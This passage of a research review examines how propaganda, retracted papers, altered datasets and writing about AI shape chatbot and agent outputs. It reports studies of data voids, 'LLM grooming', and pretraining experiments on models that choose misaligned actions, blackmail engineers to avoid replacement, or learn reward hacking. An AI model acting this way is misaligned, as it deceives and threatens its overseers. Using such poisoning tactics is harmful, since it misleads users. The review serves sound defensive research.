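No reliable document had ever used the word "bixonimania", so a search for it could return only the fakes. This was an extreme case of a data void, a search term for which few or no reliable sources exist. In 2025, researchers disagreed about how much data voids, rather than deliberate manipulation, explained why chatbots were repeating Russian propaganda.

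The propaganda came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argued that the intended audience was AI systems. Researchers call this tactic of targeting large language models (LLMs) "LLM grooming".

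NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. For each claim, its analysts asked one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one written as if by a user trying to generate misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim.

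| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45, on 15 claims | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two studies differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than on how often they linked to it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what the chatbots did with the pages they found, which depends heavily on the question they were asked.

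Two-thirds of NewsGuard's questions either assumed the claim was true or tried to produce misinformation. Even if the neutral questions had produced no false answers, a 50% failure rate on the others would have given an overall rate of 33%. For example, NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in the country, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

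Leading questions cannot be the whole explanation. NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four chatbots said they had. The staged video behind this claim had appeared only in February 2025, so there may have been few reliable pages about it when NewsGuard ran its test. Fact-checkers later published some. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both the effigy and the Truth Social claims and linked to fact-checks.

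The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, so it is impossible to work out how much each difference contributed.

The best evidence for data voids is that all 34 answers with Pravda links in the study by Alyukov and colleagues were responses to questions about obscure claims. Ten of the 13 questions were of this kind, half of them taken from NewsGuard and half written to match particular Pravda stories. The other three were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. When many reliable pages cover a claim, a few propaganda pages are unlikely to reach the top of the search results.

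The study's thirteen questions are too few to represent everything people ask, however often the researchers repeat them. Nearly all of the links came from Copilot, so the pattern may partly reflect how one company's search works.

The two explanations are also compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the topic. But anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without aiming at them. A paper mill can do the same when it sells a paper on a molecule that nobody else has studied.

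The links to Pravda pages are evidence of retrieval, but neither study shows that the network changed any model's weights. The network's material can also reach search results indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X cited the network's sites.

### Retracted papers in AI search tools

A retracted paper should be easier for a search tool to handle than propaganda, because the journal has already issued a warning that the tool can check. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a random sample of papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex had 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. By contrast, about 79% of the retracted papers in the training corpus peS2o had no mention of their retraction anywhere else in the corpus. A tool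 that consulted OpenAlex before answering could therefore warn users about nearly all of the older retractions, even if its model had learned nothing about them.

In 2025 many AI research tools did not flag retracted papers. For *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), MIT Technology Review tested four AI research assistants in June with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none mentioned a retraction. After Consensus added retraction data to its search system from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch, it cited only five of the papers in August.

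Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, ten of them the most cited and five the most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are marketed specifically for research, did not do so for any paper.

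The first two questions are the most realistic, since a user who asks about a retraction already suspects one. When asked these, Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases and SciSpace in 8. The team suggests that research tools did badly because several use their own databases and do not update them regularly. They tested the July version of Consensus, so its result may not reflect the improvement that MIT Technology Review found in August.

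A chatbot can be right to cite a retracted paper, as long as it also mentions the retraction. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one, so the retracted paper was the correct answer. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in just over 60% of those. Grok 3 used them in 69 and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

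Chatbots do not reliably identify retracted papers in a reference list. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, most of them by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with very many retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of sound papers by other people named Boldt. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on his reputation instead of looking up each paper.

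A tool that catches retracted papers in its own database can still miss one that a user uploads as a PDF. The librarian Aaron Tay points out this gap in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. The file may have been saved before the retraction and have no retraction label.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on how they handle such papers:

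score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

An answer with 20 supporting citations would score 0.95 if one of them was to a retracted paper without a warning. Retracted papers are rare, so nearly every system would score close to 1 on most subjects, and the test is useful mainly in fields with a lot of fraud.

All of these tests used 2025 versions of the tools, often the free ones, and current versions may do better. But even a perfect check for retractions would leave most suspected paper-mill products in the search results, because journals have not retracted them.

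### AI agents that download altered data

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can search for a dataset, analyse it and write up the results. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when one of the available datasets and its accompanying description are false. The test did not involve a fabricated paper.

The team took real data on five topics:

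- immigration and fertility in Europe
- discrimination in hiring
- police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars compared with human drivers in California
- whether using generative AI reduces people's motivation in later tasks

For each topic, the researchers made two altered versions of the data that supported opposite false conclusions, and gave the agents access to one version at a time. They kept the files in private repositories that looked public to the agents, so that no false data reached the open internet. One researcher altered the data, and another independently wrote the research questions, which did not mention any dataset.

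The study tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each topic, each agent received three versions of the question, ranging from a single neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. Five runs of each combination of agent, topic and wording made 450 in total. Another model scored the results. A researcher also scored a tenth of the runs, and the two sets of scores agreed well.

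The agents retrieved the altered data in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs they reported a false finding without any caveat, and in another 9.78% they reported one with a caveat or some suspicion. They flagged a problem with the data in 27 runs (6%), attributing it to honest error in 23 and recognising deliberate manipulation in four. The direction of the false conclusion made no measurable difference.

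The retrieval rate may be higher than in ordinary use because the team told the agents to try a purpose-built search tool before searching the wider web. That instruction had less effect on what the agents did after retrieval. In 59% of the runs where they downloaded the altered data, the agents reported a false finding without a caveat.

Gemini reported such findings in 62.0% of its runs, Claude in 55.3% and Codex in 31.3%. By topic, the rate ranged from 35.6% for vehicle safety to 68.9% for generative AI and motivation. The longer questions about vehicle safety included an instruction to look for differences in how accidents are reported, which probably made the agents more careful with the data. Research on AI and motivation is new and its findings conflict, so the agents had less prior knowledge to challenge a false result.

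Agents drew fewer false conclusions when asked more demanding questions, but they did not get better at recognising false data. With the shortest question, they retrieved the altered data in 90.67% of runs and drew a false conclusion in 61.33%. With the most critical question, they did so in 76.67% and 26.67% of runs. The drop in retrieval, which Gyevnár and colleagues emphasise, explains only part of the improvement, because the share of false conclusions among runs that retrieved the data also fell, from about 68% to 35%. Agents often dropped the data because they judged them unsuitable for the analysis, but they did not reliably flag problems more often.

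Some agents attributed false credentials to the altered data. One claimed that the data came from a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their plan in advance. In other runs, the misleading description led the agent to question the genuine dataset. Agents that found the genuine data alongside the altered data did not always correct the error.

### Checking where data come from

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two remedies in another 450 runs, using the shortest questions. For one, they instructed the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. Agents given this instruction still reported a false finding without a caveat in 16.67% of runs. They used the altered data almost as often as before, in 80.7% of runs compared with 86.0%, but drew more cautious conclusions.

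The other remedy added a provenance audit to the persona. The agent had to carry out five checks on each dataset:

1. Look for credible papers that cite it.
2. Look at signs of use, such as downloads.
3. Look for statistical oddities, such as impossible values.
4. Compare it with other datasets on the same topic.
5. Consider whether somebody might have manipulated it.

With the audit, agents flagged the altered data in 77.33% of runs and never reported a false finding without a caveat. They still used the data in 40% of runs. In most of those, they identified the manipulation or kept the false result out of their findings, but in 8.67% of all runs they reported a false result with a caveat or partial suspicion.

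Zero failures in 150 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, and the rate could be higher against somebody who knew about the audit and tried to pass it. Download counts, for example, are easy to inflate. Using several agents might add some protection, because they tended to notice the manipulation in different runs. With the persona alone, detection rose by 41 percentage points when the data counted as flagged if any one of the three agents noticed a problem.

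The audit also flagged genuine datasets as unfit for use in three cases, which the team reports as a false positive rate of 2%. If altered data are rare, most warnings could still be false. For example, if 10 of 10,000 datasets were altered, at these rates the audit would flag about 8 of them and 200 genuine ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. A warning is therefore a reason for a person to check the data, since automatically discarding every flagged dataset would remove far more genuine datasets than altered ones.

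Comparison with other datasets on the same topic was the strongest predictor of whether the agent rated a dataset as high risk, followed by the search for statistical oddities. This is encouraging for well-studied subjects, where a false dataset has to contradict several sound ones. The audit is likely to be weakest on new questions, where there may be no other datasets to compare.

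## Whether fabricated literature distorts what models believe about AI safety and governance

Many questions about AI safety and governance are too new for an agent to check one dataset against another, so the field seems vulnerable to fabricated literature. How vulnerable it is depends on which of two effects is being considered.

Text about AI can give a model false beliefs about AI, such as a wrong idea of what a law requires or how often a safety measure fails. It can also change how the model behaves, for example by making it more willing to deceive the people who supervise it. Either effect can occur without the other. A model trained on many true reports of AIs blackmailing engineers might become more inclined to blackmail without learning anything false. A fabricated paper on the cost of complying with a law could teach a model a false figure without affecting its behavior.

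Researchers have directly tested the effect on behaviour, but nobody appears to have tested whether fabricated sources make models less accurate about AI safety or governance.

### How text about AI changes behaviour

A language model addressed as an AI assistant produces the kind of text it predicts an AI assistant would write. That prediction is based partly on what people have written about AI. If much of that writing describes AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off, the model may come to act the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means pursuing aims that developers and users do not want.

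Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 500 billion tokens of web text, then about 50 billion in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses better data. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

- The filtered model read very little about AI, because a list of banned terms removed most such documents.
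- The unfiltered model read whatever the web text contained.
- The third model read the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave.
- The fourth read the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and film plots. Each described an AI in a difficult situation, what it did, and why it rejected the alternative.

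The team then gave the models 4,174 questions that asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values instead of the developers' goals. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in these. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads to new situations.

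The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices. In the tests after post-training, the team told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Left in | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Left in, plus misaligned AIs throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
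| Left in, plus aligned AIs throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Left in, plus misaligned AIs only at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

In models that had not yet been post-trained, training on ordinary text about AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 31% to 45% on the article questions and from 22% to 40% on the textbook questions. Adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training raised the rate further, to 51%, on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, cutting the rates to 9% and 6%.

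The ordinary text included genuine research on AI safety and much else. The filter removed any document that named OpenAI or the villain of a science-fiction film, used terms such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". Tice and colleagues accepted deleting some unrelated documents in order to miss as little text about AI as possible. Genuine safety writing may therefore have contributed to the rise in misaligned choices, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of fiction or general writing about machine learning.

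### What survives post-training

After all the models went through the same post-training, the differences between them shrank but did not disappear. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still made the fewest misaligned choices, at 9% on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

The model given extra documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training made misaligned choices 21% of the time, less often than the unfiltered model and even the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. A model given the documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining did not show this benefit and still made misaligned choices 43% of the time after post-training.

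The team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. They averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt, which reduces the influence of wording but does not show how much the results would vary between identical training runs. The post-training also focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly covered the topics of the questions, deception and power-seeking.

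A larger model showed much less effect in realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents. One version was trained on documents about aligned AIs, another on documents about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason using mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

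The three versions still differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the original study. In conversation-based tests, the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs did about as well as the one trained on documents about aligned AIs, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

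Anthropic got a stronger result with different documents. In tests, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that because Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining in unfamiliar situations. They think these expectations came mainly from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

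Researchers further trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. This cut the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents also persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. In one set of stories, they added friendly AIs to old novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful AI companion. These stories worked much worse than documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because most of each story was about something else. The content of the documents evidently matters a lot, which may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic got different results.

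Findings also differ on timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late in training gave most of the benefit. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the training documents and found that a model's priorities changed only if the reflections were included from the start, though adding them late was enough to make the model resist users who tried to trick it into harmful answers. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models with identical later alignment training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

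### Why truth matters little for behaviour

Anthropic's openly fictional stories made the model behave better, but factual documents can make a model behave worse. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Models given factual descriptions of reward hacks, and then trained on tasks with such flaws, reliably learned to exploit the flaws.

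This effect depends more on what a document shows AIs doing than on whether it is true. An invented experiment in which an AI deceives its supervisors would probably influence a model much as a genuine one would. Removing fabricated papers from a corpus would therefore offer little protection, because genuine reports of AI deception would remain. Removing those too would deprive models of knowledge that safety researchers need them to have, and the experiments suggest that adding examples of AIs behaving well works better than removal.

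Fabricated papers are also too few to have much effect of this kind. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of synthetic text in the main stage of pretraining. At 6,700 tokens per paper, that equals about 750,000 papers, nearly twice the number of suspected mill papers from 2000 to 2022 in all of science. Even the 500 million tokens used in their late-stage experiments equal about 75,000 papers, all of which would have to be about how AIs behave. Paper mills almost certainly could not supply that much text on the subject, though news, fiction and genuine research could.

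### How accurate models are about AI policy

A direct test of whether fabricated literature distorts a model's beliefs would vary the quality of the model's sources and measure its accuracy on questions about AI safety or governance. Existing tests measure accuracy without varying the sources. Their results can still put an upper bound on the damage for the questions they cover.

Models did well on general knowledge of AI governance even in 2025. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models 99 multiple-choice questions from a practice exam for AI governance professionals. The models averaged about 89% without being able to look anything up. They did worse on narrower subjects in related privacy exams, correctly answering about two-thirds of the questions on the laws of individual US states and less than half of those on emerging technologies. Those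 topics had only 14 and 11 questions, and the questions may have been harder, but we would expect this pattern if accuracy depends on how much has been written about a subject.

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested knowledge of a single law, the EU AI Act, in much more detail. They wrote 110 open-ended questions, each with up to five criteria for a correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search met every criterion on 89% of the questions, and an older search-based assistant, from early 2025, did so on 71%. In a harder version, the question came at the end of a long conversation, and the user then suggested that the answer might contain errors. GPT-5.5's score fell to 85%, while the older assistant's rose to 77%, apparently because it improved poor answers when challenged.

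Fabricated sources could therefore have caused errors in at most 11% of GPT-5.5's answers in the standard test, and probably in far fewer. The most common failures were omissions and hedging. On one question, nearly every system lost marks for answering "not necessarily" when the experts wanted a plain "no". A fake paper would also have to contradict the official text of the Act, which is easy to find.

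Outdated sources may be a bigger problem than fabricated ones. Virgolin and colleagues based their test on the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July changed some deadlines and added prohibitions, so a model that relies on a genuine guide from the spring could now give the wrong deadline.

Applying the law is harder than describing it. *AIReg-Bench*, a 2025 test of compliance judgements, gave ten models technical documents about AI systems and asked how well each system complied with the Act. All the models agreed at least moderately with legal experts, but some tended to judge compliance too generously. The models had nothing else to read during the test, so a fabricated search result cannot have caused this leniency.

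### Errors that need no fabricated papers

Models also have systematic biases about AI that probably have causes other than fabricated literature. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In a survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

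A user who consults several models could easily and wrongly conclude that experts agree on a figure of about 10%. The models had no web access, so the figure must have come from training. Kauk suggests that it reflects an average of what people have written, including published surveys, and that post-training shaped it further. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. Genuine documents are enough to explain this false consensus, but a fabricated survey could shift the figure because only a few large surveys exist.

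*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models overrate AI in other ways. Models predicted a salary about 10% higher for the same job when it had an AI-related title instead of an ordinary one. They also overestimated how many degrees AI programmes award, and by more than they did for similar computing programmes. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some models play down controversies about the companies that made them, possibly because of how those companies train them.

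These biases make it hard to tell from a model's errors whether fabricated papers influenced it. If a model overstates the benefits of AI, the cause could be a fake study, marketing copy, enthusiastic journalism or the developer's choices.

### Which questions are most at risk

The earlier experiments suggest that the danger depends on how much sound material exists on a question and whether anyone has a reason to fabricate material about it. The table ranks four kinds of question by these two conditions. The ranking is an inference that nobody has tested.

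| Kind of question | Example | Main weakness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered concepts | What is reward hacking? | Few, because many independent sources explain it | Low |
| Recent figures | How many serious incidents did AI developers report last year? | Old figures stay online, and few pages carry the new one | Moderate |
| Effects of particular regulations | Did California's 2025 AI safety law reduce serious incidents? | Few evaluations exist, and companies and campaigners care about the answer | High |
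| Claims resting on one or two studies | How much does an AI tool increase the output of industrial scientists? | One fabricated study can be most of the evidence | Highest |

Fabricated papers are least likely to distort what models believe about concepts, because the training data would also contain hundreds of sound explanations of the same concept. In training experiments, models rarely adopted a false version of a fact when it made up only a tenth of the training text about that fact.

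Recent figures are a problem mainly when a model uses search. They are often missing from its training data, so it depends on the few pages that the search returns. But an official source usually exists, and a model that finds it can correct a false figure.

There may be no authoritative source on the effects of a regulation. A statute specifies what companies must do, but only a study can show whether they complied and whether it helped. Such studies take years, while people argue about the effects from the day the law passes. A false evaluation could therefore be the only one available for a long time.

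The materials-discovery preprint that MIT disowned belongs in the last group, because a model asked about its subject in early 2025 would have had little other evidence to compare it with. The data-alteration experiments suggest the same pattern, since agents reported false findings much more often about AI and motivation than about vehicle safety.

Questions about the same subject can fall in every row. A model can define "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with little risk of error, but if a user asks by what percentage red teaming reduces accidents, the answer may depend on a single paper.

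### Is distortion likely?

Fabricated papers may well do little damage in this field today, because mills have little reason to write about AI safety and models are becoming more reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the leading models now hallucinate less, which should reduce the number of invented references in new policy papers if their authors use those models.

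Post-training and live search are weaker defences against fabricated literature than they seem. Post-training can teach a model to express doubt, but it cannot fill gaps in the research. Search gives a model access to corrections and to the current text of a law, but it may do more harm than good in a data void, where few reliable sources exist.

The strongest reason for concern is that somebody could fill those voids on purpose. AI companies, their competitors, campaign groups and governments all have an interest in whether people think a regulation works. At the prices the mills advertise, buying every author place on ten papers would cost about $30,000, which is little for a large company. Using a language model to write the papers would cost much less, and a repository would host them for free. Nobody appears to have documented such a campaign on AI regulation, but the Pravda network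 has published millions of articles on other political subjects.

An interested party could more safely distort the literature by paying for genuine research and publishing only the favourable results. Detectors of fabricated papers would not flag these studies, and nobody could force a journal to retract them. The total risk of distortion is therefore larger than the risk from fabrication alone.

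Models' errors could spread unusually far because officials use models to write policies, as South Africa's withdrawn draft shows, and researchers use them to evaluate policies. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares the scores that different models give to laws and policies. If a government repeats a model's false claim, other models may be more likely to accept it, since Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer information from governments to information from individuals.

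Fabricated papers probably have almost no effect on what models believe about established concepts or the text of major laws. They could plausibly mislead models about the effects of a new policy, or about any result that depends on one or two studies. Whether they have already done so is unknown.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

Researchers could find out by training models on corpora that differ only in their suspect papers:

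1. Collect papers and reports on AI safety and governance up to a fixed date, and add them to a general corpus.
2. Flag every paper that a journal has retracted, that matches a mill's advertisement, or that cites several works which do not exist.
3. Train one model on everything, a second without learning from the flagged papers, and a third without learning from an equal number of unflagged papers on the same topics.
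4. Give all three the same post-training and the same questions.

The third model is necessary because removing text about AI can change a model even if the text is sound, as the filtering experiment showed. If fabricated papers cause errors, the second model should be more accurate than the other two.

Minder and colleagues left unwanted documents in the training data rather than deleting them, but ignored the model's prediction errors on them, so the model did not learn to reproduce their text. This method would keep the comparison exact, because every model can process the same documents in the same order.

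The questions need independently established answers, for example from a statute, an official record or data that the researchers have checked. Ratings of policies would be unsuitable, because without a correct score nobody can tell which models a fabricated paper has misled. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* compared scores for the EU's Digital Markets Act on antitrust, and a model calibrated to a detailed rubric gave it 50, while four general-purpose models gave it between 79 and 100. On some questions about the effects of regulation, the correct answer will be that no good evidence exists, and a model should lose marks for confidently giving a number.

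Virgolin and colleagues offer a practical way to mark open-ended answers. A model checked each answer against written criteria, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 judgements in a sample. The researchers should fix the questions and criteria before training starts, so they cannot choose the ones that show an effect.

The number of questions determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose *n* is the number of questions, and *d* is the share of them that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level:

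smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(*d* / *n*)

If the models differ on 10% of questions, a set of 1,000 questions could detect a difference of about 2.8 percentage points. Within each of the four kinds in the table, 250 questions could detect a difference of 5.6 points. A set of 110, the size of the EU AI Act test, could detect only differences of about 8.4 points or more. Detecting a one-point difference would take nearly 8,000 questions.

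Most questions should therefore concern claims that the flagged papers make. If these papers addressed only 5% of the questions and changed the answer to a fifth of those, overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point, a drop probably too small to detect with 1,000 questions.

Training runs also vary by chance, which the formula doesn't account for. Three runs of each version would give some idea of the variation. Nine models would cost about $315,000 at the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues estimate. Continuing to train an existing model would be much cheaper, but the disagreement over early and late training means the result might not hold for a model trained on the same papers from the start.

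A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret if the corpus contained only a few dozen flagged papers. The researchers could therefore add a test in which they write false papers on a random half of the questions for one model and on the other half for a second. They would then check whether each model did worse on the questions its false papers covered. By varying the false papers' share of the literature on each question from 1% to 25%, they could estimate how much fabrication it takes to change an answer. They would have to keep the false papers and the models private.

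Kauk's proposal to withhold published estimates of AI risk from training would usefully check the method. If a model trained without the surveys still produced the 10% figure, either the figure comes from another source or the experiment cannot detect the influence of a small literature.

A version that tests only search would need no training. Researchers could ask existing models the same questions twice, once with a private search index that includes the flagged papers and once with an index that excludes them. This would cost far less and could include the leading commercial models, which outsiders cannot retrain.
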